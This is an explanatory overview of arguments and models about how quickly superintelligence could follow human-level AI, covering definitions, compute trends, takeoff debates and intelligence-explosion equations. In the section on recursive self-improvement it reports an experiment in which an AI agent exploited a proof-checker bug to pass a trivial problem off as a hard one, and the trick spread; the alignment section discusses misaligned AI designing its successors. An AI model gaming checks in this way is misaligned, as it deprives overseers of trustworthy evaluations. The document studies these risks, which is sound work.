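# Superintelligence and how soon it could follow human-level AI

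## What superintelligence means and what the claim says

A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to persuasion and scientific discovery. None exists yet. Some AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters argue that one could arrive within months or a few years of human-level AI, meaning AI that performs about as well as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their main reason is that AI research is itself cognitive work, so AI systems that can do it will help build better systems, which will in turn help build even better ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). If the loop keeps speeding up progress for a sustained period, they call the result an intelligence explosion.

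Human-level AI is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence is often called ASI, and the period between them is often called takeoff. People describe a takeoff as fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, but they use different cutoffs. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* counted minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. A one-year takeoff is fast by the standards of current forecasts but moderate by Bostrom's.

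When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question from how long the takeoff from there to superintelligence will last. A person can doubt that human-level AI is near and still expect a short takeoff. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he thought "within years" was a not unreasonable guess for the steps from there to superintelligence.

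### Where the gap starts and where it ends

The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. The machine would have to outperform the best individual at every activity. The word "all" matters because designing machines is one of these activities, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from there. Chalmers notes that Good expected such a machine by 2000. Good was wrong about the date, but this isn't evidence either way about how long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would be.

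Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, softened "all" by defining a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious, but it excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom wrote that these can do things no individual can, but that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

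*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines a superintelligence as an AI that outperforms large collectives of human experts at virtually everything people do. In the paper's thought experiment, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The AI has to beat them reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experiment excludes later technology because a group free to use any tool could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem.

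Forecasters who want to quantify the gap need a more exact definition. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines an ASI as being twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Suppose the best person in some job is four standard deviations above the median, roughly one person in 30,000. The ASI would then be eight standard deviations above that person and twelve above the median, a level no one in any human population could be expected to reach. Chalmers used a looser and probably much higher bar, under which a superintelligence is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

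Definitions of human-level AI also vary. Chalmers and the DeepMind group both set the level at about the average or median person. Google (2025) described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which leaves open which humans. The AI Futures Project has largely abandoned the term because people use it so differently. The economist Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, doubts that the concept is well defined and sees a continuum with no special point on it. That is a fair complaint about the word, but we can still ask how soon superintelligence could follow human-level AI if we specify which two points on the continuum we mean.

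The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence can vary greatly depending on how each is defined. Bostrom's 2014 book, as summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes superintelligence of speed, of numbers working together, and of quality. Imagine that a company trains an AI that just matches the median person at most cognitive tasks, then runs a hundred thousand copies of it at high speed. If speed or numbers are enough, the gap might be close to zero, since the company needs more chips but no new discoveries. If quality is required, somebody still has to invent a better AI, because the copies cannot think of what the best physicist thinks of.

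Genewein and colleagues make two points that suggest a shorter gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. First, current models already beat people at many tasks and lag at others, so the first AI to reach the human median on every task will be far above it on many, and will already have some of the abilities that superintelligence requires. Second, they grant that a system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence. Someone who uses that threshold will report a shorter gap than someone who requires an AI to outperform whole research fields, even if they agree about what will happen and when.

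Here, human-level AI means AI that is roughly as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best individuals at nearly all of them. DeepMind's threshold is stricter.

### Three links in a chain

The claim that superintelligence could come soon after human-level AI joins three smaller claims:

- AI reaches human level.
- AI automates AI research.
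- The AI that comes out of that research is superhuman in nearly every field.

Chalmers had already divided the argument into three steps, at slightly different points: there will be human-level AI; soon after, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, superintelligence. To be conservative, he took "soon after" to mean within decades. He made every step conditional on there being no "defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of will to go on, or active prevention. The condition still applies, since those who argue for a short takeoff don't think it would happen in a world that had decided to stop it.

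The middle step has changed since 2010. Chalmers required an AI smarter than any person, while present-day forecasters require one that can do a particular job, which is easier to test for. With this change, the steps may also happen out of order. An AI could take over AI research while it was still worse than most people at, say, interpreting what it sees. Recursive self-improvement would then be under way before AI reached human level in general, which would shorten the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

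Each link in the chain could fail. Current methods might never produce human-level AI if they lack something that people have. Human-level AI might fail to automate research because it costs more to run than a researcher earns, or because it writes code well but chooses experiments badly. If research is automated, its problems might get harder faster than the AI improves. Or it might produce a system that is brilliant at AI research but ordinary at other things. This last possibility gets less attention than it deserves, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its model translates skill at AI research into general skill only "very roughly". The whole chain is also less likely to hold than it may seem. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 50% chance.

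### The markers forecasters use

Since "human-level" is so slippery, forecasters date the later links with two narrower milestones.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and now expect an SAR in 2027. The definition in the 2025 model is more technical and has two parts. First, the AI has to replace all of a company's programmers while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. Second, using 1% of that computing power, it has to match the "research taste" of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best human researcher. Research taste is skill at picking directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The limits on computing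 power matter because an AI that needed all of the company's chips to do the research would not speed it up.

A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project makes this definition testable by asking whether the system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, a category that excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing. The system doesn't have to automate all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them at once with half the country's AI computing power.

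SAR is the point at which AI has automated AI research. TED-AI is a demanding milestone between SAR and superintelligence, because a single persistent weakness in a field unrelated to AI research would be enough to delay it.

### Compute, and how fast it grows

AI companies use computing power, or "compute", in three main ways. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model for users. Experiments test research ideas, often in small trial runs whose results nobody outside the company sees.

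The final training run, which produces the finished model, takes a small share of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. For two much smaller Chinese companies, they estimate that final runs took about 23% at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai. Serving models to users is a separate expense. The research institute Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on compute for research and development.

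The split matters for a takeoff because each use of compute limits something different. A company can copy its automated researchers until it runs out of chips to run them on, but testing their ideas also takes compute for experiments, and making more copies doesn't add any.

Better algorithms get more performance from the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given level of performance takes, has improved steadily. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system of 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. For a company, needing a third of the compute for the same result is equivalent to having three times the chips. Effective compute combines both factors by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

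The DeepMind group estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold each year. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, and companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars. Raw computing power therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. Algorithms also get three times as efficient each year, which raises the factor to 3.75 × 3 = 11.25. The group rounds this down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of a thousand in three years and ten billion in ten years.

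All three factors are uncertain, and their errors multiply. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year rather than threefold, which would raise the product to 22.5. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the factor for 2023 to 2025 between 16 and 60, counting only the falling compute needed to match what earlier models could do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure already includes both better chips and higher spending, so multiplying it by threefold algorithmic progress gives only 7.5. The leading companies are growing faster than the industry, with compute spending rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. About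 tenfold a year is a reasonable but rough middle figure.

Ten times the effective compute does not necessarily make an AI ten times as capable. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, then tenfold growth in effective compute each year yields steady progress of one step a year. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think it is impossible to say definitively how ability scales with effective compute.

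New chips need factories, which take years to build. In a takeoff of a few months, the stock of chips would barely grow, and the factor of 3.75 in the worked example would shrink towards one. Automated researchers would have to get almost all their progress from better algorithms. An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion.

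### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has not yet completed any of the three links. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as human-level. AI systems have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. They have translated a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes. They have also begun to speed up AI research. Lifland and colleagues calculate, from estimates about Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, that AI now makes the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

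### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern system until it behaves well in the situations they can check, rather than programming its aims directly, and its behaviour there may not reveal what it will do elsewhere. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, advanced AI is likely to pursue goals of its own. Good wrote in 1965 that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Most quotations omit that condition, but the novelist Vinge includes it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Recursive self-improvement makes misalignment more dangerous, because an AI researcher with the wrong aims would help to design its own successors, and in a short takeoff people would have only months to notice. Lifland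 and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and they want an industry-wide pause before anyone builds one.

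## Arguments that the gap would be short

The oldest argument for a short gap comes from Good, who argued that a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had already presented a version that requires only a machine good enough at design for people to use it to design a better one. This earlier version is closer to how forecasters think today, because it starts from skill at one job.

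The 1965 inference is conceptual, and no experiment could refute it. But it doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to build. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might take ten years to build a successor slightly better than itself, which would be too gradual to count as an explosion. The comparison with "any man however clever" is also a problem, because modern AI systems are designed by companies of thousands of people. A machine could be a better engineer than any one of them but worse than all of them together.

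### Does a smarter designer build a proportionately smarter machine?

Chalmers tried to fill in the missing steps from human-level AI to an AI smarter than any person. He assumed that people will build human-level AI by a method they can then improve. Some methods don't allow this. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to do it more skilfully and get geniuses. Simulating a brain might not allow it either, since a more exact copy of a brain isn't a smarter one. Machine learning does, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. AI companies now use machine learning, so the assumption looks stronger today than it did in 2010. It could still fail if people are near the upper limit of possible intelligence, but it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had only just reached that limit.

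The step from there to superintelligence depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If each gain is instead half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21% above where they started.

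The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains could shrink with each step. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers pointed out that he had stipulated steps of a fixed minimum size, so shrinking steps don't break the argument's logic. That leaves open whether real steps would stay that large, which logic can't settle.

His own evidence was thin. He compared Alan Turing with an average person and noted that a fairly small difference in design ability seems to have separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but were much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't link design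 ability to intelligence.

Chalmers wrote that his argument for superintelligence works without any notion of general intelligence if some narrower ability can be used to improve itself. His example is programming, since better programmers write programs that are better at programming. The improvement also doesn't have to continue forever, only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But this version of the argument needs a further premise, that improving the narrower ability also improves others, which Chalmers called a substantive open question. Researchers could test both premises by checking how much more a better model contributes to building its successor, and whether gains in programming carry over to other fields.

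A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. If a superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher, and training teachers is a kind of teaching, then a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, and Chalmers suggested that the limits of the human brain would make the gains shrink. AI differs in that developers can change the learner's design as well as its lessons, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument proves very little by itself.

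### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras machine-learning library, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He wrote that most people with extremely high IQs don't do anything extraordinary, and that much of what a modern person can do comes from books, tools and institutions. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore gain little. Chollet also argued that civilisation already improves itself, since science produces tools that speed up science. Yet progress has been roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because every improvement in one part of the system is held back by other parts.

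Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, replied that the comparison between people is too narrow. Human brains differ much less from each other than they do from chimpanzee brains, and a chimpanzee raised in a human environment doesn't become a scientist. So brains matter a great deal, even if surroundings do too. Chalmers had already told critics who raised similar points about bodies and culture that developers can build these in. AI companies have largely done this for culture by training their models on much of what people have written and giving them tools and colleagues.

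Friction is the harder part of the objection to answer, and its strength depends on the field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI agents doing AI research can quickly test whether a change helped, while biology research may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive results from the physical world. Genewein and colleagues describe a related worry they call the abstraction barrier. They think it highly improbable that a present-day model, trained on just as much text but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If AI can only recombine concepts that people already have, going further would require it to form new ones from raw observation and check them against reality, which takes physical time.

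Chollet's objection is therefore weaker against fast progress in AI research than against fast progress in every field. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and programming well before it becomes superhuman at medicine, and it would need to be superhuman at all of them to count as superintelligence.

### Effort divided by difficulty

In his 2014 book, Bostrom expressed the argument as a fraction. As *Superintelligence 6* explains it, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). The formula is close to a definition, because difficulty here just means the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, so any error in the argument would be in what Bostrom assumed about the two quantities.

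Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling its intelligence doubles the research effort. If the difficulty of further improvement stays the same, progress becomes twice as fast, and intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty doubles too, progress continues at its old speed. If the difficulty halves, progress becomes four times as fast. Bostrom used this assumption in his most dramatic example, in which, according to Thorstad's summary, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

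Bostrom cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence of falling difficulty. He supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort stayed about the same. Thorstad answers that keeping chips on trend took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Computers also did not become 33 million times more intelligent, even though a chip now holds 33 million times as many transistors. The history that Bostrom cited is therefore evidence of rising difficulty.

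MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* notes that Bostrom offered the equations "for illustration only" and expected them to fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. He therefore wasn't predicting infinite intelligence, but the problems with his historical evidence remain. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader also found the rest of his case that AI would be easy to improve weak. It relied on one-time gains, such as using spare hardware or feeding a system existing books, which AI companies had probably used up already. This reader thought the argument for a short gap has to rest on a huge increase in effort.

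### Where the extra effort would come from

Computers could supply that increase. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and the second one costs as much as the first. A company that has trained one AI researcher can copy it, including everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues list several other advantages that grow with computing power. An AI can think faster on faster chips, keep far more in working memory, and take in several books in seconds. Copies of the same model can also share what they learn by pooling the adjustments that training makes to their internal numbers, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

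Suppose a company trains its first human-level system in 100 days on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's internal numbers, and running the finished model takes roughly two, so the same chips can run the model on three times as many tokens in the same time. That is 60 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 600 billion a day. Suppose also that a person thinks at ten tokens a second for eight hours a day, or 288,000 tokens a day. The chips that trained the system could then run about two million copies of it, each doing a full day's work.

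This calculation is rough, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, and an AI may need far more tokens than a person to solve the same problem. But even if the result is ten times too high, the company would still gain 200,000 workers on the day training ends. Chan and colleagues similarly estimate that, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading company's current computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

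Copying also addresses a weakness in Good's argument. A machine that is only better than the best individual engineer may still be worse than a company at designing machines, but a hundred thousand copies working together might not be. Chalmers went further, arguing that numbers and speed would nearly be enough for superintelligence on their own. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, and argued that it would be far beyond us even if none of its thoughts were deeper than a physicist's.

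The number of copies would also grow. If better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a given model threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, the same chips can run a hundred times as many copies after a little over four years. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

Programs can be copied, but how much research the copies would add has to be measured, and the case for a short gap is weaker on this point. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) defends the idea of an intelligence explosion against its philosophical critics, and assumes by default that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on an online forum, a commenter objected that each new human researcher brings new ideas, training and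 background, while each AI is an identical clone. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment in which a top AI company can either duplicate Ava, a talented researcher, or hire more people. Since the company has already hired the best people it could find, each new hire would probably be worse than Ava. Copies of Ava could also retrain and develop ideas of their own. The commenter accepted that a few Avas would help, but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would become a "groupthink factory" because they would all share Ava's blind spots.

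Copies of a human-level AI should help a lot with work that splits into separate pieces, such as writing and debugging code, and much less with choosing a company's direction. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical models gain from working as a group. More copies also don't provide more chips to run experiments on.

In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that computers double in speed with every two years of work by their designers. Once AIs are the designers, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year because the AIs now run twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. But faster designers don't speed up the construction of a chip factory. Yudkowsky later marked the essay "obsolete".

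### How long would progress have to accelerate?

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the assumption that growth would then keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Many things grow at an accelerating rate for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model implied that on the same trend it would become infinite by 2026, but the population in 2026 is about eight billion.

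Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that AI would undergo an intelligence explosion. Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. The slowest part of a process also limits its overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow, the whole is only ten times faster. Energy, materials and the laws of physics impose further limits. Thorstad doesn't claim that these obstacles make an explosion impossible, but he thinks they put the burden of proof on those who predict one, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has met it.

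The usual reply to the argument that research gets harder as a field advances is that AI could supply many more researchers. Genewein and colleagues observe that an 18-fold increase in human chip researchers took decades, while a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips over from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. The extra copies would speed up only the thinking part of research, and they wouldn't be enough if difficulty later rose faster than the number of copies. Whether it would is an empirical question.

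Thorstad's argument from performance is less convincing. He cites findings that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in, for example, chess ratings, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear gains in rating mean exponential gains in odds. Chalmers had already made the general point that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another on which it doesn't. How fast intelligence appears to grow therefore depends partly on the scale used, so it is safer to ask how long it takes to get from one concrete milestone to another.

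The most important reply to Thorstad is that a short gap requires much less than the singularity hypothesis he attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a strong version of that hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position: the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but changes large enough to matter for safety could still happen in a short time. For example, if automated research made progress ten times as fast for two years and then ran into every obstacle on Thorstad's list, those two years would still have produced twenty years of progress at the earlier rate.

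Thorstad allows that ideas getting harder to find may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objection is therefore strong if superintelligence means AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, but weaker if it only means AI far better than the best people at nearly everything.

### Four routes beyond human level

Self-improvement isn't the only way to get past human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which companies could follow at the same time.

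One route from human-level AI to superintelligence is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. It is the only route with a long record to extrapolate from, but nobody knows how much more capable scaling will make the systems. Brute-force search fails on many problems, including chess, where programs became strong by searching cleverly. Good human-written text may also run out later this decade, so models would have to learn more from simulations and their own attempts. Still, according to the paper, it is hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. The paper suggests that the main question is whether companies can afford to keep scaling for long enough.

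Another route is a new paradigm, such as a very different architecture or training method. This could produce a sudden jump or nothing at all, and past trends are little help in predicting it.

AI systems could also become superintelligent as a group, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist can. Human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, but an AI chief executive could, fairly literally, talk to every employee. Groups of AIs might be run centrally like this, or form through markets in which specialised AIs buy each other's services.

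The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues split into three kinds by analogy with human evolution. First, AI can improve its own code and design, which corresponds to genetic change. Second, it can produce proofs, tools and worked solutions for later systems to learn from, which corresponds to culture. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way, learning from games against itself while its basic design stayed fixed. Third, AI systems can specialise and divide up the work, as humans do. Einstein, for example, was able to develop general relativity because other people grew his food.

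All of these loops need a reliable way to tell whether a new version is better, and this may be their weakest point. In one experiment the paper describes, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. An AI company that improved its models against a flawed test could likewise raise their scores without making them more capable, and people would be less able to notice once the models were above human level.

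The case for a short gap is more robust for having four routes, since only one has to work. But the routes aren't independent. All four depend on computing power, and a shortage of chips or of trustworthy tests could slow several of them at once.

### One system or many?

The economist Robin Hanson, often counted among the sceptics, accepts that machine intelligence could bring very fast growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites his 2001 model as one that makes explosive economic growth highly plausible. Hanson doubts that one system would get far ahead of everyone else. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and again in 2014 in response to Bostrom's book, he argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations, spread across organisations that copy, buy and build on each other's work. A small project could overtake the world in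 weeks only if it found an improvement far larger than is normal in the history of technology and kept it to itself.

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence may be an exception. He later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed every earlier Go program after 40 days of playing against itself. Hanson answered that success at one narrow game is little evidence of general ability.

The record so far supports Hanson's view. AI is now developed by companies rather than by a project in a basement, and Chan and colleagues report that these companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Rivals also make similar discoveries at about the same time. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain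 logic problems take to solve.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that recursive self-improvement during a takeoff would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old rate. Ideas might still leak, and rivals might accelerate too, so a lead that large is possible but far from certain.

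Hanson's objection matters much more for who would hold power after a takeoff than for how long the takeoff would last, because several companies could go through a fast takeoff at the same time. Competition might even shorten it, since a company with close rivals has less reason to stop and check one generation of AI before using it to build the next.

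## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

Bostrom's fraction, effort divided by difficulty, doesn't say how fast either quantity changes as AI improves. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion fill this gap with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with the current algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive that labour is.

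The exponent λ (lambda) captures duplicated effort. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.75, it makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) captures how ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes about 41% longer than the one before. Economies have escaped this slowdown by adding researchers. As Ord explains, Jones thought that better technology had let the population grow exponentially, and that this in turn kept technology growing exponentially.

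Automation changes where the researchers come from. Suppose AI does all the research, and C is the computing power that runs it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Substituting this for L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of software efficiency has two opposing effects on the percentage growth rate of efficiency. It supplies more AI researchers, which multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and uses up easy ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, or r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

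The research nonprofit Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example in which one AI writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency needs two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next two doublings need six papers and then eighteen, they take three months and then four and a half, so progress keeps slowing. If they need only three papers and then four and a half, they take six weeks and then about five, so progress keeps speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

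The equation gives the same pattern. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and λ = 0.75. The table shows how long later doublings take, in months, for three values of β.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.75 (r = 1) | β = 1 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Third doubling | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.8 | 4 | 19 |
| All ten | 21 | 40 | 98 |

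With β = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes 16% less time than the last, and with β = 1, each takes 19% longer. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, which takes less than two years with β = 0.5 and more than eight with β = 1. If the trend with β = 0.5 continued, efficiency would become infinite after about 25 months, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

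The value of r shows whether successive doublings get shorter or longer, but not by how much. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and ten take about 30 months instead of 21. The starting pace matters too. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 but automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer, but software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Superintelligence could therefore follow human-level AI quickly even if r is below 1, provided automation speeds up research enough at the start.

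### Simulating the push, the returns and the limits

Davidson and Houlden combined these factors in a simulation for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when AI has fully automated AI research at a company, and holds the company's computing power fixed from then on. The results depend mostly on three uncertain numbers: how much automation speeds up software progress at first, how large r is, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

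To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This gives it 900 times as much research labour. But the AIs partly duplicate each other's work, and they have no more computing power for experiments than the humans had. Under a simple formula that allows for both problems, software progress becomes 15 times as fast. Estimates based on small surveys of AI researchers ranged from about 10 to 28 times as fast. To be cautious, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

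Their median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They assume that labour accounts for half of the input to research and computing power for the other half, which in effect halves λ from 0.6 to 0.3. With β = 0.25, r is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. At these values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so the feedback is barely strong enough to speed up progress.

The limits on software are the most speculative part. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate all AI research takes about 10^28 operations to train, while a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24. Such an AI could therefore become 10,000 times as efficient by matching how efficiently a person learns. They guess that a further four to ten factors of ten lie beyond the human brain, partly because a brain receives very little data for its size and much of that data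 is irrelevant to any one job. Allowing for uncertainty in the gap between the AI and a person too, they put the limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches this limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings in efficiency needed to reach the limit, and progress then slows.

They express the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. They assume that software and computing power each contributed half of recent progress, so the simulated AIs have to make six years of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

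| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The one-year figures depend less on the feedback loop than they seem to, and largely on guesses about the initial speed-up. If progress continued at its initial pace, a software speed-up of six or more would fit three years of overall progress into one. With the assumed range spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of such a speed-up is about 60%. The chance of a speed-up of 20 or more, which would fit ten years into one, is about 17%. Both figures are almost identical to the simulation's. The loop matters more for the most sudden outcomes. At a constant pace, the chance of fitting three years into four months would be about 21%, roughly half of what the simulation gives.

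Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. In one, the company must retrain its models from scratch and uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training runs. This hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%. They think this is because they gave that version a higher r and more distant limits, so the increase doesn't show that gradual automation makes an explosion bigger.

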